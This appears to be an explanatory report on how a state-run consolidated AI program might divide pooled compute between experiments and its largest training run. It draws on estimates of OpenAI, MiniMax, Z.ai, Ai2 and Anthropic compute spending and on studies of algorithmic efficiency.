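# Dividing compute between experiments and the largest training run in a consolidated AI program

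## What the compute is used for, and what a consolidated program would decide

Companies that develop large AI models depend on computing power, or compute, which is the working time of many thousands of specialised chips. They use it to train the models they release, to run experiments that help researchers find out how to train them, and to run finished models for customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that training the released models took a minority of the compute spending on research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

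Each company now decides for itself how to divide its compute between experiments and its largest training run. If a government took over several companies' chips and ran them as one project, someone would have to decide this for the whole pool. The project could train a far larger model than any company could alone, or run many more experiments, including some of a size that no company has tried. Some people worry that a single giant training run would leave too little compute for research that makes training more efficient, so the project would have one very large model and improve slowly afterwards. Whether they are right depends on what the experiments are for.

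### Units

Training a model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

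Denain and Wu price a run by first turning its FLOP into GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for the main phase of training. At 25%, one GPU-hour yields about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 11 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips for 47 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $22 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many FLOP, according to Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

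### One model, from first idea to release

Suppose a researcher thinks that more computer code in the training text would improve the company's next model. She first trains two models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, one on the old mixture of text and one on the new. She then compares their errors on the same test to see whether the new mixture helps a small model. This is an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component of a training recipe to measure its effect. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. With 20 billion tokens, each of her models takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 135 GPU-hours, which is 17 hours on a server with eight chips. The 10²⁵ FLOP run above uses as much compute as about 80,000 of these models.

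Even that answer may mislead her if the run's settings suit the old recipe better than the new one. The team must choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. In a hyperparameter sweep, the team trains the same small model dozens of times with different settings to learn which ones work and whether the new recipe is still better when both recipes have good settings.

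Then comes the question of size. A scaling ladder is a series of runs of increasing size, which the team uses to predict the result of a run larger than any of them. For each run the team records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and fits a curve through the points, usually of the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute of the run, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α come from the fit. The curve gives a forecast for the big run. Two ladders, one for each recipe, also show whether the advantage of the new mixture grows or shrinks with size, since the curves can cross. Ladders are expensive at the top: if every run has ten times the compute of the one before it, the largest takes about 90% of the total.

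A derisking run is a sizeable trial meant to find faults before the final run starts. The team trains with the full recipe on a large part of the cluster and looks for problems that small tests don't trigger, such as sudden jumps in the loss, failing network links, or bugs that appear only when thousands of chips work together. These trials take up calendar time as well as chips. Berg and Ho suggest that the need for them may partly explain why training GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, took longer and required more human effort than expected.

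Other chips produce synthetic data by running an existing model instead of training a new one. The model writes problems, solutions or rewritten documents, and filters remove the bad ones. The team also has to run more ablations to test whether the resulting training text improves a model trained on it.

The team has made most of its choices before the final pre-training run starts. Over weeks or months, the chips process trillions of tokens. At each step, they compute the model's predictions of the next token at every position in a batch of text, measure the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Researchers compare the loss with their forecast and restart from a saved copy when something breaks.

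Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a usable product. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the chip time goes into generating the attempts, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation here than in pre-training. Finally, the company tests the model to see whether it is worth releasing.

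Real development is less orderly than this. Post-training needs its own ablations and sweeps, teams go back several steps when a ladder gives poor results, and some large models are never released to the public.

### What counts as an experiment

The final training run includes both pre-training and post-training, and produces the weights (the finished parameters) of a released model. Experiment compute is all the other compute used to develop models. R&D compute is the sum of experiment compute and the compute for the final training run, and excludes serving customers. Inference compute is used to run trained models, either for customers or as AI agents that do research.

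"Experiment" in this sense is much broader than the everyday word. It covers the researcher's 135 GPU-hours, the synthetic data, a run that crashed after a month, and a finished model as large as the company's flagship that management decided not to sell. Releasing a model can later reclassify its compute from experiment to final training run. A high share of experiment compute therefore does not by itself show that a developer runs many small tests, because a few large unreleased models could account for the same share. The difference matters a good deal when someone proposes to cut "experiments" to make room for a bigger run.

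### What experiments buy

The main return on experiments is a better training recipe. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a recipe that reaches the same level with half the FLOP doubles efficiency. As a simple measure, they use the compute needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would consider what models can do beyond predicting text and how the gains depend on scale, so the figure does not carry over directly to the largest models.

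Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In an invented example, last year's recipe has an efficiency of 1, and a developer has two plans for the same stock of chips. Under the first, it uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final run and has little left for experiments, which raise efficiency to 1.5, so effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵. Under the second, it limits the final run to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and experiments more, which raises efficiency to 3 and effective compute to 7.5 × 10²⁵. The smaller run gives the better model here, but the order would reverse if the return on experiments were weak enough. The developer can also reuse the better recipe in next year's run, which it cannot do with the GPU-hours of a final run.

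### What a consolidated program is

Berg and Ho set out three features of what people mean by a "Manhattan Project for AI": the US government initiates the project, it consolidates private-sector AI resources such as compute, and total investment in compute reaches a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. They put those peaks at 0.4% of US GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025 terms. On those assumptions, they projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by the end of 2027. They said they were not recommending or predicting such a project.

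The idea has had official backing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. This was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report.

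Here, a consolidated program means a state-directed project that brings the compute of several AI developers under one allocation authority. Of Berg and Ho's three features, only pooling creates the problem of dividing the chips. A government could spend Apollo-sized sums on its own data centres without affecting the companies' experiments. If it instead took over the existing chips without adding any, it would immediately have to choose between training runs and experiments.

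### What the US government has done

By the end of November 2026, the US government had set up a science program and several task forces, but it had not pooled the compute of the frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models.

President Trump launched the science program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order's provisions are more modest. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, train scientific models on federal data, and give researchers AI agents that test hypotheses. Companies take part through partnership agreements, and the order does not require developers to hand over chips. Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting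 on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that the 24 companies that had signed on by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, did so for scientific purposes only.

Companies have since pledged some compute. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits and access to models. Eleven technology companies pledged another $2.4 billion on 8 October, including $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. These pledges are credits and tools rather than cash, and the White House gave no delivery period, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. OpenAI's pledge equals about 4% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates it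 spent on R&D compute in 2024 alone, and companies that donate credits still decide how to use the rest of their chips.

The state's own machines are small by comparison. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reported in November that Lux, the first supercomputer dedicated to Genesis, has just over 4,000 AMD chips and spends half of its time on Genesis projects such as fusion plant design and river forecasting. Measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Lux has somewhat more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project had 27 million. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, far below Manhattan Project spending, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that funding limits its scale.

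The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is less like a consolidated program than its name suggests. It is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the role of government, and it will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* A similarly named task force at the Justice Department, public since November, deals with law enforcement.

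In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) made the case for a takeover. Months earlier, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued the opposite. For now, a consolidated program in the United States is a proposal, so any account of how it would divide its chips has to draw on the practice of companies and older public programs.

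### The claim to be examined

The worry about a giant run is that a consolidated program that put its pooled chips into one enormous final training run would leave too little compute for algorithmic progress, the growth of algorithmic efficiency over time. This claim depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

1. Experiments drive algorithmic progress. If better recipes came mostly from theory, or from copying rivals, a program could cut its experiments and lose little.

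2. Small experiments cannot stand in for large ones. Some experiments must be near-frontier, meaning large enough, relative to the final run, for their results to carry over to it. If the researcher's billion-parameter models told her everything, a program could keep its research going on a sliver of its chips.

3. Labour cannot stand in for experiments. Economists call the ease of such a swap the elasticity of substitution. Where it is high, more researchers, or AI agents doing research, could make up for missing chips by choosing and designing tests better. Where it is low, extra talent waits in a queue for compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of experiment compute as a possible bottleneck for this reason, even when capable AI does the research.

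4. A giant run takes chips that experiments need. This is a matter of GPU-hours rather than percentages. Experiments could get a smaller share of a pooled stock and still have more chips than any one company gives them today, and a run that occupies the whole cluster for three months leaves it free for the other nine.

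## How developers divide their compute, as far as it has been measured

Developers of large models rarely publish how much of their compute goes into final training runs. Outsiders can estimate it by taking what a company spent on R&D compute, subtracting the estimated cost of training its released models, and attributing the rest to experiments. Epoch AI has done this for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A few open laboratories have counted the GPU-hours behind their own models, which takes much less guesswork, but those models are far smaller than OpenAI's.

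### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, starting from press coverage of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost "amortized", or spread, over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. Training and research together come to $5 billion of R&D compute. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its rental bills cover essentially everything it used. They exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products.

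Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, a preview of the reasoning model o3, and the video generator Sora Turbo. It put the total at about $500 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. The other $4.5 billion went to everything the previous section called experiment compute.

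GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI knew more about the model's training cluster than about the number of FLOP used, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so it estimated the cost by multiplying chips by hours by price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about 63,000 chips running for four months, or 185 million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $390 million. Using the low end of every range gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

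Even the high figure would be only a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute, so final runs probably took a minority of it, though the 10% figure is less certain. The accounting assumption matters less. With no spread, R&D compute would be $4 billion and final runs 12% of it. With a three-year spread, R&D compute would be $6 billion and final runs 8% of it. The source documents date from September and rely on projections for the last quarter of the year, which is harder to correct for.

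### From a prospectus to a percentage

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed how much they had spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu used these figures to repeat the exercise. Their method has five steps.

1. Take R&D compute spending from the prospectus. MiniMax spent $141 million in the four quarters to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the four quarters to June 2025.
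2. List the models that each company released in a window shifted one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development before it releases the model. For MiniMax, that window is the calendar year 2025.
3. Look up or estimate the FLOP of each model's final run, counting a base model only once when the company also released a fine-tuned version of it.
4. Convert the FLOP into dollars.
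5. Divide the total by the R&D compute spending.

The fourth step uses the formula from the previous section, which gave a cost of about $22 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $12 million, and at 15% and $3 it costs $56 million. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In each draw they used one utilisation and one price for all of a company's models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. The errors therefore do not average out across models, because if chips were cheaper than assumed, every run on the list was cheaper.

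| Developer and period of spending | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide, but they quantify them for only one variant of the estimate, which excludes MiniMax's Hailuo family of video models. In that variant, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They treat this figure as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the denominator.

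This variant was tested because the cost of one model, Hailuo 02, is so uncertain. The median estimate is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, and the upper end exceeds the central estimate for all of MiniMax's models together. With the other models held at their median, MiniMax's share ranges from 16% to 48% depending on the cost of Hailuo 02. MiniMax's split could therefore be much like OpenAI's or close to half and half.

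Z.ai's spending figure covers fees for rented compute but not hardware the company owns, so its true final-run share may be below 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI comparison of company accounts lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu attribute to four quarters. If the shorter period is right, MiniMax's share is also too high.

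Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At the midpoints, the same number of FLOP costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. The choice of range had limited effect on cost estimates for models from 2024, when most training compute went into pre-training, but it will matter more as companies expand reinforcement learning.

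### What the percentages leave out

All three shares are shares of spending, and experiments usually yield fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs. Between experiments, chips sit idle, jobs fail, and researchers stop to debug, whereas a company keeps a final run going as steadily as it can. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' share would rise from 9.6% of spending to about 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, and from 22.6% to about 37% at MiniMax. The difference would be smaller where reinforcement learning is a large part of the final run, because it also uses chips inefficiently.

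Release dates can distort the ratio even more. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 and released it in late February 2025, a month before Epoch AI's window closed. If OpenAI had waited until April to release it, about $390 million would have counted as spending on experiments instead of final runs, and the final-run share for 2024 would have dropped to about 2%, even though OpenAI had used its chips in the same way. A single year's ratio is therefore a poor guide to the split a company would choose as a steady policy.

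The accounts also do not show how much of the other $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on large models that failed or that it never released. By the estimate above, the full $4.5 billion would have paid for about eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5, though OpenAI almost certainly did not spend it that way.

The same documents also seem to contradict Epoch AI's split. OpenAI reported $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training, a ratio of 1 to 3 that economists have used to estimate how well labour can replace compute (discussed in a later section). In Epoch AI's split, experiments outweigh final runs by about 9 to 1. If "training" means final runs and "research" means experiments, one of the two splits must be badly wrong.

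Both can be right, because they define training differently. The $3 billion in training costs is six times Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of released models. Even with the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, those runs leave well over $1 billion of the training costs unexplained. OpenAI most likely also counts derisking runs, failed runs and unreleased models as training. Nobody outside the company knows what it includes, which is why Epoch AI merged the two categories. The 1 to 3 ratio also compares a cost spread over several years with one that may not have been. Under Epoch AI's two-year assumption, the ratio of actual spending in 2024 was closer to 2 to 3.

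The ratio of 1 to 3 may be a hint about the size of runs, but it is not evidence that developers spend most of their R&D compute on the models they ship. If OpenAI uses "training" only for big runs, then big runs took most of its R&D compute, and most of them did not produce a released model.

### Accounts in GPU-hours

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' weights, code and training data. The open accounts for Olmo 3, a family of language models it released in November 2025, show about 1.49 million GPU-hours for final runs and 6.85 million for development. Final runs therefore took 18% of the total, a figure that doesn't rely on estimates of price or utilisation.

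Even 18% overstates the final run's share, because the 6.85 million hours exclude those Ai2 used to generate synthetic training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This report counts synthetic data generation as experiment compute. The Frontier hours cannot be added directly to the total, because Frontier uses older AMD chips that do less work per hour than H100s.

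In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues at Ai2 measured the electricity use, carbon emissions and water use of a series of Ai2's earlier models, with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. They found that development had about half the impact of training. Final runs would then account for about two-thirds of the total, compared with less than a fifth for Olmo 3.

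Part of the difference may come from how many models a laboratory releases. The earlier series covered many sizes, and the compute for every released model counts as final-run compute, even if the model served mainly as one step in a scaling study. Development also became more complicated, since Olmo 3 includes reasoning models that go through several stages of post-training, each with its own data and settings to test. Two sets of accounts from one laboratory are not enough to tell which of these mattered more, but they show that final runs do not take a fixed fraction of R&D compute, even at the same laboratory a year or so apart.

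At $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3's final runs and development together cost about $17 million, less than half of one percent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Ai2's 18% is similar to the shares in the table, but the budgets differ by a factor of 300, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### A few runs use most of the compute

Unlike a prospectus, a laboratory's logs can also show how big its experiments were. The most useful evidence comes from a study of Moshi, a speech model built by the Paris laboratory Kyutai. Across the project, 13% of the runs used nearly 90% of the compute, so these runs used, on average, about 60 times as much compute as the rest.

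This is roughly what one would expect from how teams work. The billion-parameter models in the previous section's example took about 135 GPU-hours each, so a thousand of them take 135,000. A single derisking run with a tenth of the compute of the 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 1.1 million GPU-hours, about eight times as much. In a scaling ladder whose runs grow by a factor of ten, the largest run likewise takes most of the compute.

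So two statements that sound incompatible are both true. Most experiments are small, and most experiment compute goes to a few large runs.

If OpenAI's experiments were distributed like Moshi's, its small runs cost about $450 million in 2024, nearly as much as its final runs. To double its spending on final runs, OpenAI could have cancelled every small experiment or cut its large experiments by about an eighth. Cutting the large experiments looks far less damaging, unless they are the ones whose results carry over to the final run. A program that wanted to increase its spending on final runs fivefold would have to cut large experiments, because cancelling all the small ones would pay for less than a quarter of the increase.

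Moshi is not representative of frontier language models, and part of the concentration may come from its final training. A developer that runs more hyperparameter sweeps, or fewer mid-sized trials, would spread its compute more evenly across runs. But at every developer, runs of one size use ten or a hundred times as much compute as runs of the next size down, so it takes an enormous number of small runs to outweigh the large ones.

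### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's largest final training run did not grow in 2025, even though the company had several times more compute than in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces this to post-training. Until OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, developers used little compute for post-training compared with pre-training. Then they found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced large gains for relatively little compute. OpenAI could achieve larger gains for the same money by applying a lot of this training to a smaller base model than by pre-training another very large one.

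OpenAI could in principle have combined a base model as large as GPT-4.5 with post-training to match. But it would first have had to collect more training problems and run more experiments to learn how the new method behaves at that size, which would have taken longer at a time when competitors were releasing models every few months. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, since post-training would itself require a lot of compute as developers scaled it up.

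The case is relevant to the worry about a giant run. OpenAI had the chips for a larger run but chose a smaller one because research had produced a better recipe. A program that had committed in advance to the largest possible pre-training run in 2025 would have made the wrong choice. However, this is only one case, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

OpenAI's R&D budget probably grew in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year, and that its compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, R&D had taken nearly three-quarters of the spending. The same page puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion and that a little over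 $8 billion of it went to R&D, up from $5 billion in 2024.

R&D's share of compute fell because customers took so much of the new capacity, but R&D still gained a great deal of compute. Nobody has published a 2025 estimate comparable with the 9.6% final-run share for 2024. That share may well have fallen in 2025, since the flagship run was smaller and the budget larger, but OpenAI also released many other models that year.

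### What the 2026 filings add

The best recent disclosure is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware subtracted that $2.38 billion and up to $640 million for free access to Claude, Anthropic's model. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves about half.

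Anthropic's R&D share therefore rose, while OpenAI's had fallen the year before. It rose even though Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over those twelve months and, according to the filing, customer demand consistently exceeded the available compute. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers, but evidently did not do so on any large scale. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the filing does not disclose how it decides the split.

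The $5.93 billion does not exactly match R&D compute as defined here, because "internal use" means running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, and much of that is inference. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported in September that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Running them to write code or analyse results is inference, though it uses chips that might otherwise train experimental models. As developers rely more on such agents, experiments and final training runs will account for a smaller share of research spending.

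The breakdown does not list final training runs separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September disclosure on which Soni reported, covers the allocation of compute, but the figure Soni gives divides it by purpose. Safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research in a sample week in July. This figure is conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. The disclosure is still a useful precedent, since it shows that a developer can classify its research compute by purpose and publish the result, and developers could do the same for final runs.

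OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, has put off its listing until next year, so its accounts are not yet public. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, listed in June. According to a passage from its prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Even during a flagship run, SpaceX judged that renting some of its chips to a competitor was worth more than using them for its own experiments. Either party can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back for a larger run.

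All of the measured shares come from budgets smaller than those the leading developers have now. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that still went to training, research and internal use, Anthropic spent more on them in three months than OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024. It is unknown whether a tenth of such a budget still goes to final runs.

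### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company that trails the leaders should be able to skip some of their experiments. It can read their papers, hire their staff, study how their models behave, or train on text those models generate (distillation). Just knowing that something can be done sometimes helps. Denain and Wu therefore predict that followers use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs than leaders do.

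MiniMax fits, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. There is also evidence of copying, since Anthropic has accused MiniMax of a distillation campaign that extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is 12.3%, close to OpenAI's, even though it too was well behind the frontier. There are faint signs that Z.ai also learned from Claude, as its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. But that could just as well come from AI-generated text on the web, and Denain and Wu give it little weight.

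The MiniMax result depends heavily on the Hailuo video models. Without them, the central estimate is about the same as Z.ai's, but it is a lower bound, so the two companies may still differ. Denain and Wu rightly conclude that three companies are too few to decide the matter. Ai2's 18% for Olmo 3 would be a fourth case, but Ai2 aims to produce research that others can reuse, so it has reasons to run experiments that a commercial follower would skip.

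Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is more sceptical about how much followers gain from copying. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they copy has not removed their need to experiment. A follower's advantage from copying is also smaller if the leader copies too. The large laboratories read the academic literature and can copy from open models, and researchers move in both directions between poorer and richer institutions.

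Shares may be the wrong thing to compare. According to the table, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments in a year, Z.ai about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. Whatever share of their own budgets went to research, the two Chinese companies did it with a small fraction of the compute OpenAI used. If they reached a given level of capability a year after OpenAI for a twentieth of the cost, followers would need far fewer experiments, even if they spent the same share of their compute on them. Nobody has published the data needed to test this, which is each company's full R&D cost of reaching the same capability.

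A consolidated program would have difficulty relying on others to test ideas first. If it absorbed the leading American developers, it would gain their results and end the duplication between them, but they would no longer be rivals that could learn from one another. Only foreign developers, open laboratories and universities would remain outside, most with a small fraction of its compute. The program would therefore have to run its own experiments on ideas that can be tested only on large clusters.

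## What experiments contribute to progress, and how large they must be

The worry about a giant run rests on two assumptions that are each partly right: that experiments are what make training more efficient, and that some of those experiments have to be large. Researchers found many of the ideas in today's training recipes with very little compute. But some ideas help large models far more than small ones, and nobody can reliably identify those ideas without training a fairly large model.

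### How fast training becomes more efficient

The most quoted estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published results of 230 language models. They estimated a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

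Later estimates of this kind are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates with central values from factors of 3 to 20 a year and error bars from about 1.1 to 300. The essay's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

Researchers who train models themselves find much slower progress than those who compare published ones. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose a representative model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them from scratch. They found that the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a factor of about 1.6 when the data and model size stay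 fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the larger training budgets of 2023 and got 2.1.

| Source | Evidence | Scope | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published results of 230 models | Pre-training | 3× |
| Epoch AI | A guess informed by several estimates | All training | 10× |
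| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Pre-training | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Pre-training | 1.57× |

Some of the gap arises because only Epoch AI's guess covers post-training. One estimate on Epoch AI's list is that early reasoning models matched conventional ones on maths and science tests with about a tenth of the training compute.

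Patel and Han found that better text data contributed more than better model recipes between 2019 and 2025, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with 3.7. They left out synthetic data and distillation, which can save far more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, so counting only the small model's FLOP makes the gain look enormous.

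Comparisons of published models also have a statistical problem. The factor of three was estimated on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good recipes at any given moment, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Comparing just two models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

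Estimates can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, compares three estimates in which the compute needed halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are about training and the third is about the cost of running finished models, so they don't confirm one another.

Patel and Han's largest runs also used a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so they could not reveal gains that appear only in large models. The evidence fits yearly gains of several times at the frontier, if data and post-training are included, and about 1.5 times for pre-training small models.

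How to divide compute between experiments and the final run depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, losing six months of research is equivalent to cutting the final run to a third of its size. If it grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same loss is equivalent to cutting the run to four-fifths.

### Trial and error

These estimates track how training efficiency has improved over time, but they don't show what caused the gains. The usual explanation is trial and error. Researchers think of many changes, most of which do nothing or do harm, and they have to train models to find out which ones help. If that is right, algorithmic progress depends largely on experiment compute, and a program that cut its experiments could not count on the past decade's trend continuing.

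The historical record can't show how much experiments contributed to progress, because the other possible causes grew at the same time. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold each year, the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold, and efficiency roughly tripled. More researchers, more experiments or larger final runs could each have produced the gains.

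Barnett (2025) used a more direct method in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in its Llama 3 models or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how much hardware the researchers had, because some ideas need many chips at once but little total computation.

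Some of the results are startlingly small. The last column below converts Barnett's FLOP into H100 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters at each training step | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of nearly all language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 45 |
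| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 150 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the same result faster and with less memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 700 |

One server with eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in these five papers in about five days. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result, but they still needed hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, needed a cluster with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

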